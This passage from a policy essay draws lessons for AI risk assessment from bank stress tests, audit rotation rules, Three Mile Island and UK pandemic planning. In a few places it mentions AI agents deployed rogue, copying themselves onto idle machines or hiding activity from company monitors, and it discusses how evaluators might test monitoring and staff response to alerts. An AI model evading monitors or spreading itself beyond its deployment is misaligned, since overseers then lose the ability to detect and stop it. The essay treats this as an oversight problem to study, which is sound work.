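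His solution was to add "exploratory" scenarios that do not affect the buffer. Supervisors can make these as unusual as they like and use the results to question banks about their risk management. This is close to a core-plus-rotation design in which only the core has automatic consequences, a feature that the AI proposals discussed so far lack.

Former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo had also suggested extra scenarios in a speech the previous October, as bankregblog notes. The Fed tried the first one in its 2023 test. It combined a sudden shock to financial markets with a milder recession and more inflation than usual. Banks generally lost less on trading than in the standard shock, but their largest counterparties (the firms that owe them the most when markets move) were different. A supervisor looking only at the standard test would therefore have watched the wrong firms if inflation had been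 the problem.

The 2024 exploratory analysis added the failure of five large hedge funds and stresses on banks' funding during high inflation. The Fed found that the biggest banks had material exposure to hedge funds but could withstand the losses.

Neither result was alarming. The reassuring result about inflation was useful because banks had just failed after interest rates rose, though critics could say that the extra work mostly confirmed what supervisors hoped. Barr admits that the 2023 exercise left out unrealised losses from interest-rate risk, so adding an inflation scenario did not ensure that the Fed tested the risk most relevant to those failures.

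The standard test can also turn up useful surprises, and it still did in 2018 despite its fixed design. Barr says that year's round revealed that one firm had highly concentrated exposures to counterparties, and that the firm fixed the problem promptly after hearing from its supervisors.

He also expected that a fairly small number of scenarios might be enough, because large banks have only a few business models and a limited set of variables drives their losses. Running five scenarios is affordable if all five use the same loan data and most of the same models.

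### Should banks see the test in advance?

The banks wanted more predictability. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. According to Hintze (2026), the complaint was that opaque models led to volatile capital requirements.

The banks have two substantive arguments for disclosure. First, the test sets a binding requirement on a private company, so the banks say its models and scenarios have the force of law, and laws are usually public. Second, predictable requirements make planning easier. A bank that knows how much capital a new line of business will need can decide whether to enter it. The Fed itself argued in its 2025 proposal that this could increase lending to households and businesses.

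Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. When the Fed put its 2026 scenarios out for comment, one commenter could not reproduce the numbers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes to the Proposed 2026 Stress* (2026), the economy shrank by 4.8% in the proposed scenario, but the commenter calculated that the Fed's published model implied about 4.1%. The Fed responded by publishing more of the method. A commenter also found a plus sign in an equation that should have been a minus. The model the Fed ran had the right sign and the mistake was only in the public document, though outsiders could not have known that before.

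Few people did this checking. The Fed received five comments on the whole package. Publishing a method makes outside scrutiny possible, but it doesn't ensure that experts have the time to provide it, and banks have the strongest reason to do the work.

Barr criticised the change in a 2025 speech. He argued that banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and stay quiet about the parts that underestimate risk, so comments could make the test steadily more lenient. Each revision to a model will also need a new round of comments, which makes the test slower to respond to new risks. And banks that know the details can arrange their balance sheets to do well in the test without becoming safer.

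One commenter on the 2026 scenarios said that inviting public comment would make them more repetitive and more tied to past events. Another warned that predictable scenarios would give the public "false comfort". Other commenters welcomed the change.

Much of the surprise in the old stress tests came from their timing. According to the 2019 policy statement, the test applied to each bank's position on December 31, and the Fed published the final scenarios after that date but by February 15, so banks could not rearrange their loans to suit the scenarios. One commenter at the time asked the Fed to keep publishing the scenarios after the snapshot date for this reason. But for the 2026 test, the Fed published its proposed scenarios on October 24, 2025, more than two months before the December 31 snapshot. The Fed has considered moving the snapshot to September 30, which would restore the old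 order if the scenarios still came out in October.

The Federal Reserve (2026) froze the capital buffers until 2027. It also said the final 2026 scenarios were "substantially similar" to the proposed ones, so the first round of comments did not visibly weaken the test. It is too early to judge Barr's prediction, because the effect of steady pressure over many rounds would be hard to see after only one.

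On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to make the new system permanent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments on the scenarios every year, and on any material change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. The Fed estimates that these changes will reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, but Barr dissented because he thought the test would lose credibility (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). In December the trade groups told a court that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

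Averaging two years of results makes a bank's capital requirement steadier but slower to reflect a change in projected losses. If the projected loss of capital rises from 3 points one year to 5 the next, the requirement reflects only 4, because the previous year's result counts for half.

The same rule also adds some variety, because banks with large trading operations will now face two market shocks each year. The Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss for each bank, so a bank that protects itself against one shock could still do badly in the other. The rule therefore increases variety while reducing surprise, although people in the dispute tend to treat the two as the same thing. Barr's exploratory scenarios could also add variety without surprise, since supervisors could publish them long in advance and still learn something from the answers.

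### What happens when supervisors repeat a test

The clearest failure of a repeated stress test happened before the Fed ran its first, and it involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set part of their required capital. They kept passing it, but the government had to take both companies over in September 2008.

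Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined that failure in a 2015 working paper, which Barr cites as a warning about tests that become formulaic. They focused on one important component, the model of how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform, and compared its predictions with what borrowers later did. They found two main problems. The regulator never updated the model's structure or parameters while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending changed, and the scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each problem led the regulator to underestimate losses substantially and so require too little capital.

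The regulator was right to focus its test on mortgage losses, which destroyed the two companies. Rotating through interest rates, fraud and computer failures would probably have left even less time for mortgage losses. The regulator's mistake was keeping the same methods, rather than keeping the same threat model. The AI equivalent would be METR studying rogue deployment every quarter for six years with the tasks it wrote for the first round.

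In a 2015 working paper for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Glasserman and Tangirala compared the published losses from successive rounds of the Fed's stress tests. For banks that took both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who had read the 2013 results could have guessed most of the 2014 results. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the results had become more predictable and arguably less informative.

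The word "arguably" is warranted, because predictable results can also be accurate. A bank with many credit-card loans will lose more in a recession than one with few, and it will probably still have many credit-card loans next year. If the ranking of banks really is stable, an accurate test will keep producing the same ranking. A predictable test can still be worth repeating, as with a monthly smoke alarm check. The finding is more useful for deciding where to put extra effort, because supervisors would have learned much less from another near-identical round than from asking a different question.

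Glasserman and Tangirala found the same pattern across the scenarios within the 2014 test, where the banks and loan types that lost most in one scenario also lost most in the other. This suggests that the Fed lost little information when it dropped the adverse scenario, since a second recession that is only milder doesn't test a different weakness. They recommended more diverse scenarios, which the Fed later tried to provide with its exploratory ones.

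The study covers a few early rounds, and both the Fed's models and the banks have changed since. It measures how predictable the results were but doesn't show that banks made them predictable by adapting to the test.

Some direct evidence shows banks adapting to stress tests, although most of it comes from Barr, a supervisor with a firm position in the dispute. Barr describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely in the near future, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing them would have become far too expensive, so they mainly helped the banks in the test. Supervisors eventually noticed the practice and dealt with it.

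In those years, the Fed was still publishing its scenarios after the December 31 snapshot, so banks hedged without knowing the details. They knew the test would include a deep recession, which was enough to make the hedges worthwhile. Keeping the scenario secret therefore gives limited protection when everyone knows the threat model.

Banks have also adapted in ways that supervisors wanted. Their main capital ratio has risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, and Barr says they have become much better at measuring their own risks. His 2023 speech cites a 2020 study by Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, which found that banks subject to the test were less exposed to common systemic risks. Regulators introduced several other capital rules in the same period, so it is hard to know how much of this improvement the stress test caused. But a bank that holds more real capital to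 prepare for a test is safer in almost any crisis, including ones the test never simulated.

### Tests that change subject each time

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have both run something close to a rotation alongside their main tests. Barr says that since 2017 the Bank of England has used exploratory scenarios, planned for every second year, to examine risks its standard test does not cover. The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, takes part in a Europe-wide capital test every two years and picks a special theme for the years in between.

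| Exercise | Subject | What supervisors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2017 | Years of low growth, low interest rates and stronger competition | Banks expected to cope by cutting costs, but the Bank thought new technology firms could disrupt them faster than they projected |
| ECB, 2019 | Loss of funding | About half the banks could last more than four months in the most extreme case, but often less in foreign currencies |
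| Bank of England, 2021–22 | Climate change | Climate losses could reduce banks' and insurers' annual profits by an average of 10–15% |
| ECB, 2022 | Climate change | About 60% of banks had no framework for climate stress tests |
| Bank of England, 2023–24 | A market shock across banks, insurers and funds | Some funds were counting on loans that banks said they would refuse |
| ECB, 2024 | A cyberattack that disables a bank's core systems | Banks had recovery plans, but many needed improvement |

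A recession test would very likely have missed most of these findings. The best example is the mismatch between funds and banks. Funds planned to borrow in a crisis and banks planned to lend less, which was sensible for each individually. Supervisors could see the conflict only by asking both sides about the same event. A possible counterpart in AI is agents from different tests combining against one target, as happened at Hugging Face. Assessing one agent at a time would not reveal this.

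The 2024 cyber test also shows a practical way to combine coverage with depth. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire about how they would respond. The ECB then chose 28 of them to demonstrate a recovery of their systems and receive a visit from supervisors. The questionnaire alone would have shown only what each bank thought of its own plans. An AI evaluator could similarly ask a company about every threat model in each cycle and require it to prove its answers on one or two.

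These results are less conclusive than those of the main tests. The finding that 60% of banks had no framework reflects their preparation more than their safety, and the climate losses depend on projections over decades that nobody can check yet. First tests of a subject often produce results like these because the supervisor is still finding out what data exist. A rotation would have to return to a subject to get beyond that stage.

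Some evidence suggests that testing a risk once is not enough. At a conference in October 2026, more than four years after the ECB's climate stress test, the ECB's Frank Elderson said that banks still weren't treating climate and nature risks broadly or firmly enough in their capital planning. According to Bentzien, in *EZB/Elderson*, the planning in only 15% of cases covered all the risks that the banks themselves had called material. The ECB had kept pressing banks in between, so rotation alone doesn't explain the slow progress. Still, a threat can be on a bank's list and have its own stress test, yet be missing from the calculation that decides how much capital the bank holds.

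This record doesn't show whether a pure rotation would work. Both central banks could experiment with themes because they also kept running a standard capital test, so they lost little if a theme proved uninformative. An AI evaluator with six people and no standard test would take a bigger risk by rotating themes.

### How auditors rotate their checks

Auditors have the only explicit rotation rule found in either profession. The International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, cover a company's "controls", the procedures that prevent or catch mistakes and fraud. For example, a company might require a second employee to approve every payment above $10,000. To rely on this control, the auditor checks a sample of those payments to confirm that a second employee approved them.

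ISA 330 lets an auditor reuse evidence about a control from earlier audits, but the auditor must first establish whether the control has changed. If a change affects whether the old evidence is still relevant, the auditor must test the control again in the current audit. If the control hasn't changed, the auditor must test it at least once in every third audit, and must test some controls every year rather than all of them in the first year and none in the next two. To rely on a control over a "significant risk", one the auditor considers near the top of the range of risk, the auditor must always test that control in the current audit.

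The auditor rotates the tests of controls but reconsiders the list of risks every year. In the rotating design described for AI, by contrast, whole threats go unexamined until their turn. Under the audit rule, a risk can be classified as "significant" in any year, and the auditor can then no longer leave the testing of its controls to the rotation.

ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in what they test, when and how much. Employees who know the auditors' habits can otherwise hide fraud where the auditors never look. Auditors might visit a warehouse without warning, or check small accounts that they would normally ignore. A revised version of the standard, which applies to financial years starting on or after December 15, 2026, keeps this requirement.

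Auditing offers a neater answer to the argument between Barr and the banks than either side gives. A company knows the standard its accounts must meet, but not what evidence the auditor will collect, and companies don't sue auditors for not announcing which invoices they will check. This works partly because a company that passes most checks has nothing to fear from one more, whereas a different stress scenario can change a bank's capital requirement even if the bank has done nothing wrong.

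The fact that auditors follow these rules does not show that they catch more errors than they would with another pattern of testing. The three-year limit looks like a compromise between cost and caution. In some well-known cases, auditors with decades of experience and unpredictable procedures missed large frauds.

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between bank stress tests and AI risk assessments is how widely the safeguards apply. Capital absorbs losses of any kind, so a bank that builds it up for a housing crash can also use it after a trading disaster or a cyberattack. This is why a single recession scenario could make banks safer in general. AI safeguards are much more specific. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop agents from copying themselves onto idle machines. If assessors study only one threat model, the company's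 improvements will mostly protect against that one.

A fixed worst case is considerably weaker for AI than for banks. Elderson said the answer to unknown risks is to build resilience to surprises as well as write scenarios, and he listed reserves of capital, cash and operational capacity. AI developers have only a few similar measures. Strong security, a tested ability to shut agents down quickly, and staff who follow up odd alerts would help with several threats at once. A team that could assess only one thing each cycle might do better to assess those general defences than any single catastrophe.

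Banks also have decades of data on defaults, house prices and unemployment, but the model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still failed once lending changed. AI assessors have almost no record of catastrophic losses, and the system they assess changes several times a year. They therefore have more reason to revise their methods each cycle but are less able to tell whether a revision is an improvement. Barr's hope that a handful of scenarios will cover most outcomes also depends on knowing which variables drive losses. Nobody has shown that a short list of such variables exists for loss of control or manipulation.

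The audit rule's conditions suit AI assessments quite well, but its three-year limit does not. If assessments are quarterly, testing a control every third assessment means testing it every nine months. Few of an AI developer's controls would count as unchanged for that long, so most would fall under the exception for changed controls. The requirement for significant risks applies directly. An assessor who wanted to rely on Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have had to test them in every cycle, though a sample drawn only from ordinary customers would still have missed the contractor chats.

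Supervisors can also order banks to hand over data in a set format and apply one scenario to every large bank. METR needed the agreement of all four companies where it studied rogue deployment, and any of them could decline the next round if it disliked the subject. An evaluator that depends on goodwill will find it especially hard to surprise a company with a topic, because the company controls building access, passwords and redactions.

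An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by following the Fed's old calendar. The company would preserve its agents' logs, its monitoring settings and copies of its internal models on a fixed date, and the evaluator would announce the threat model only afterwards. The company could then help the evaluator navigate the material without having been able to tailor it to the threat model. This would suit questions about what agents have already done, or whether a filter was running in March. A company could still spend months training its models on a threat that everyone expects, as banks did when they bought recession hedges before seeing the scenario. Formal models of inspection cover how often such checks must happen to change behaviour.

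Barr's separation of the part of a test that has consequences from the part that explores also seems to transfer to AI assessments. If a regulator allowed a model's release only after an assessment found a low risk of loss of control, the developer could fairly ask to know the standard and would have a strong reason to argue about every detail of it. If the same assessors also spent a month on manipulation and no decision depended on the result, the developer would have less reason to dispute their questions, and they could use methods that aren't yet good enough to base a rule on. The exploratory findings would need some follow-up, though. The Fed had identified fragile funding as a gap in 2019, but four years later the test that set banks' capital still didn't include a funding shock.

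Few AI assessments trigger automatic penalties today, so developers have had little reason to dispute the choice of scenario. That will probably change if governments attach consequences to the results. American banks tolerated the Fed's secrecy for years, complained more once the test directly determined their capital requirements, and eventually got a public comment period on the scenarios. Evaluators who want the freedom to vary threat models would be wise to have it written into the rules before the results carry such consequences.

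## What happened when nuclear safety and pandemic planning relied on one worst case

American nuclear regulators and British pandemic planners each based much of their preparation on one severe event, then faced a different one. The regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a very large pipe, but in 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small valve stuck open. Britain had planned for pandemic influenza, but a coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic. Official inquiries in both cases took sworn evidence and reviewed internal documents, so the record shows in some detail how the worst case affected people's decisions. The record covers only failures, though, because nobody holds an inquiry when a worst-case plan works.

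Nuclear regulators and British pandemic planners both had the right threat model, but they then used one scenario to represent most of the threat. The regulators' threat model was a reactor core that overheats and releases radioactive material. Since 2005, Britain had ranked a pandemic as the most serious civil emergency it could face.

### The largest pipe in the reactor

Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. Water has to keep flowing past it for days, or the fuel can melt.

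A design-basis accident is one that designers must show their plant can survive without endangering the public. Regulators set several. The sudden, complete break of the largest coolant pipe, with water pouring out of both ends, dominated the design of emergency cooling.

This was a sensible place to start. A large break empties the reactor faster than a smaller one, so it determines how quickly emergency water must arrive. It also fills the surrounding containment building with steam, which determines how much pressure the building must withstand. Engineers could calculate both without knowing how likely each fault was, which nobody had the data to estimate in the 1960s.

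Reactors were also getting bigger. By the mid-1960s, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, could no longer be sure that a containment building would hold if the core of a large reactor melted. Emergency cooling therefore had to keep the core from melting, and the Commission's hearings on emergency cooling lasted more than a year.

The resulting rule, issued in 1974, gave designers a clear test. The metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F in the calculated accident. Designers had to make pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate, and assume that a safety component failed at the same time.

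The rule also required calculations for smaller breaks, but those breaks got much less attention. The government's main experiment on emergency cooling was a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT. Its first loss-of-coolant test with a working nuclear core, in December 1978, simulated a large break.

### Rasmussen's many accidents

In 1972 the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. His team's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) came out in October 1975 and examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

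The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with a safety system that has failed and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. The team combined the two to estimate the probabilities of thousands of accident sequences.

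Small breaks turned out to matter because they are more common. The team estimated that a large pipe break would happen about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a break in the smallest class, half an inch to two inches across, about once in 1,000 years. If emergency cooling failed after, say, one in 100 breaks of either size, small breaks would cause ten times as many meltdowns, even though a small break is easier to handle.

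The team put the overall chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At Surry, small breaks contributed more to the risk than large ones. At Peach Bottom, most of the risk came from "transients", disturbances such as a loss of power or of the normal water supply that force a reactor to shut down. Human error was important at both plants.

The study also found a serious risk that no analysis of the large break would have revealed. At Surry, a few valves separated the reactor's high-pressure water from low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. If those valves failed, the pipes could burst and release radioactive material outside the building. Regular testing of the valves would greatly reduce this risk at low cost.

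The study's probabilities were much less convincing. Rasmussen's team said its estimates could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the team had greatly understated this uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Data on many failures were poor, and single events that disable several safety systems at once were hard to account for. A fire had done this at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, after a worker checking for air leaks with a candle ignited the insulation around the cables.

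Lewis's group still endorsed the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It complained that research and regulation gave too little priority to transients, small breaks and human error, all of which the study had identified as important. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

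So a broad analysis can get the total badly wrong and still show that people are working on the wrong accidents. Jackson and colleagues' warning about false accuracy in AI risk models applies to the one-in-20,000 figure, but less to the finding that small breaks deserved more attention, because that finding would hold even with quite large errors in the numbers.

### Three Mile Island

The accident came two months after the NRC's statement. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, water pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

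The operators thought the valve was shut, but the light on their panel showed only whether the system had signaled it to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a gauge seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut the flow. About half the core melted. Very little radioactive material reached the public, and the average dose to people living in the area was smaller than the dose from a chest X-ray.

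So a transient had turned into a small leak, and human error had made it much worse. Rasmussen's team had emphasised all three categories, although it had not studied a reactor of this design.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had cut back the emergency cooling too. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators, but the instructions had not gone out by the time of the accident.

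In October 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by John Kemeny criticised the concentration on large breaks for leaving plants exposed to smaller accidents. A large break happens so fast that equipment must respond automatically, whereas a smaller accident can develop slowly and depend on people making the right decisions. Preparing for large breaks therefore taught the industry little about what operators would see or misunderstand in a slow accident. The commission added that combinations of minor failures happen much more often than huge accidents and deserve thorough study.

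The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who also found the fixed list of accidents inadequate. In his January 1980 report, he recommended that regulators rely heavily on quantitative risk analysis when reviewing designs and concentrate on the accident sequences that contribute most to risk.

Besides the choice of scenario, the two inquiries criticised operator training, the control room layout, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the management of both the company and the NRC.

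### Keeping the pipe and adding the trees

Plants still have to show that they can survive a large pipe break, but regulators added broader analysis over the two decades after Three Mile Island. LOFT's researchers turned to small breaks within months of the accident. The NRC introduced rules on two accidents outside the original design basis that probabilistic studies had shown to be important: a reactor that fails to shut down during a transient (1984) and a complete loss of alternating-current power (1988). In November 1988 it asked every plant to look for its own vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and in 1995 it adopted a general policy of using probabilistic analysis alongside the traditional rules.

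In this system, a plant passes or fails against the fixed accidents, and the broad analysis is used to find what they leave out. Regulators can turn a serious finding into a new fixed requirement. Barr wanted something similar for banks, but there was no defined process for bringing his exploratory scenarios into the binding test.

Operators' emergency instructions also changed. Earlier ones mostly required operators to identify the accident before responding. The new ones started from symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, so operators could keep the core cool without knowing what had broken. This kind of preparation also works for accidents nobody has listed.

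No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979, but training, maintenance and management improved over that time, so this can't all be credited to the new analysis. The change was also slow. Thirteen years passed between Rasmussen's report and the request for every operator to examine its own plant, and a serious accident happened in between.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The UK government keeps a classified list of serious risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, counts 89 risks in the 2025 register. This coverage is broad, but the government describes each risk through one "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is supposed to be challenging yet plausible.

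According to pre-pandemic guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), having every department describe a reasonable worst case keeps people from comparing the best case for floods with the worst case for terrorism. To avoid listing several scenarios with very similar consequences, officials could leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. They could also leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it. These rules keep the list of risks manageable, but they make it easy to leave out an unfamiliar disease that looks like a less likely version of influenza.

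Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. In *Module 1 report*, which covers how well the country had prepared, Hallett (2024) found that the national assessments before Covid had only two scenarios for infectious disease in people, with an enormous gap between them.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Other emerging disease: deaths |
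|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 220,000 people in the UK, a toll between those of the two planning scenarios. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic. An expert committee had called such an outbreak likely but warned that nobody could estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. According to Hallett, basing this scenario only on SARS signalled to planners that a new disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

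Officials also expected to respond differently to the two scenarios. They assumed that tracing infected people's contacts would stop the smaller outbreak, but that influenza would spread whatever anyone did. Covid required contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic, which neither response included. There may not even have been a plan for the smaller outbreak. Officials repeatedly claimed in the assessments between 2008 and 2019 that Britain had a national plan for SARS, but the inquiry asked for it and never received one.

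Hallett accepted that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to include both scenarios. She objected to leaving out everything else, since SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also wanted more attention paid to prevention, how risks combine, and whether the country had the capacity to respond.

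Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that the system was meant to identify capabilities officials could adapt quickly. She also said her unit did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Her point about resources is fair, but a few pages on a coronavirus that spread like influenza would have taken very little work compared with the plans for influenza itself.

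### What the government changed

In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one worst case alone. It said departments must already generate several scenarios, and promised to make the variations more prominent. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for "generic response capabilities", which it can use in many kinds of emergency. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) said that a review of the method would begin late that year, and that it had started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial to assess how prepared the country is for a broader range of scenarios.

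Officials had already made the pandemic scenario more general. An earlier online entry from the Cabinet Office describes a pandemic with "an unassumed transmission route", though this is hard to reconcile with the entry also calling the pandemic respiratory.

The generic pandemic scenario still appears to be largely the old influenza one. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, of those, up to 4% would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. For a population of 67 million, that gives 1.34 million people in hospital and 837,500 deaths. The UK Government's new pandemic strategy quotes the worst case from the 2025 register as 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. Keeping a severe benchmark is reasonable, but removing the name "influenza" did not produce a second scenario.

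More of the variety now appears in other documents. The new strategy distinguishes five routes of infection: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through insects or other carriers. The public health agency has also started a separate assessment, the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025), which sets out a worst case for each of a range of health threats. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* reports that one of these is the spread of drug-resistant gonorrhoea. Planners who work through that scenario have to think about self-sampling kits and alternative antibiotics, which a respiratory pandemic scenario would not require.

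The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on July 14. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the register's most severe risks are a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, both with a potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood. The government's accompanying introduction, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), spotlights six risks, starting with a pandemic of "disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. The register has also grown, with new scenarios for cyberattacks on water, police systems and digital infrastructure, and for a mass IT failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

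Officials now update risks several times a year instead of waiting for a new edition. These updates may prove as valuable as the extra scenarios, given how long the old influenza strategy went unrevised.

### How much was the scenario to blame?

Planning for a worst case helped in both fields. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. The building could withstand about twice that because its designers had prepared for the steam from a large pipe break. Its survival is a large part of why so little radioactive material escaped. The emergency pumps also worked, and the Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had left them running.

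Some of Britain's influenza preparations were useful too. Officials based much of the Coronavirus Act 2020 on a bill they had drafted for an influenza pandemic. Hospitals received protective equipment from a stockpile bought for influenza, though the stockpile contained no gowns, which staff needed for Covid.

Three Mile Island was mostly a failure to use what people already knew. The rules covered small breaks, Rasmussen's team had stressed them, and after the Davis-Besse incident engineers had described the mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. A longer list of accidents would have changed little if nobody acted on it. But planning around the large break did direct money and attention towards fast, automatic responses.

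The balance is harder to judge for Covid. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of coping with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. He had been in charge of that doctrine for 18 months, so he had reason to present it as something he inherited. His argument is still strong. If officials had replaced influenza with a coronavirus in 2011 and changed nothing else, they would still have planned to cope with several hundred thousand deaths.

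But the doctrine came partly from the scenario. John Edmunds, who models epidemics, told the inquiry that planners failed to plan for prevention because the influenza worst case was largely "unmitigated", meaning it showed what would happen if nobody intervened. Influenza also passes between people in about three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. A team that studied only influenza therefore had less reason to build a large tracing system. A second scenario with a slower-spreading disease would have made tracing look much more worthwhile.

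Officials also used the scenario badly. The 2011 strategy called for plans that would work for a wide range of scenarios beyond the worst case, but nobody worked out what those plans would involve. Officials noted in 2018 and 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they meant only minor changes. The government effectively abandoned the strategy when Covid arrived. A 2010 review had already warned that people might mistake worst cases for predictions. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports similar evidence from Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, who said the government acted slowly in early 2020 because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen.

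In both fields, the chosen event was worst in only one respect. A large break drains a reactor fastest, but a small leak is harder for operators to recognise. The influenza scenario had more deaths than Covid, but Covid required more testing and contact tracing. Planning for one worst case covers other events only if it requires everything those events would require, and neither of these cases met that condition.

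AI assessors could make the same mistake with rogue deployment. If their worst case is a highly capable agent that hides its activity from the company's monitors, they would probably spend most of their time checking whether the monitors can detect it. But at OpenAI in June 2026, an alert did reach the staff, who decided that the test could continue. The problem was closer to the one in the Three Mile Island control room, where people had to interpret warnings, than to a broken pipe. An evaluator could test for this by sending staff a realistic but ambiguous alert during a drill and seeing whether anyone stops the agents.

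The nuclear solution would be harder to copy in full. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and the plants they studied stayed much the same for years. AI assessors have neither advantage, so any probability they calculated for a whole class of catastrophe would deserve even less trust than Rasmussen's. They could still draw the event trees without assigning probabilities. For each safeguard in the worst case, they would ask what happens if it fails, if it works but staff misread it, or if someone has switched it off. This might take a few days in each cycle, and the team could keep its main scenario.

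## Experiments on incomplete lists of risks and on reusing the same tests

An event tree covers only the accidents somebody thought to include, and a list of threat models has the same limit. Omissions would matter less if readers noticed and allowed for them. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, though the experiments were about car trouble rather than AI.

### What readers miss when part of the list is gone

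In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), most of them broken down into specific causes, and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Each person imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. Other people did the same using a version with three branches removed. The instructions said that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

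Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have moved their share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of that share people moved.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
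| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students with the first shortened tree should have moved 39 percentage points into "all other problems", but moved about six. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. An incomplete list can therefore hide the missing items and make the remaining ones look more important. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Similarly, a reader of an AI risk report on two threat models might conclude that those two are most of the problem and that the problem is fairly small.

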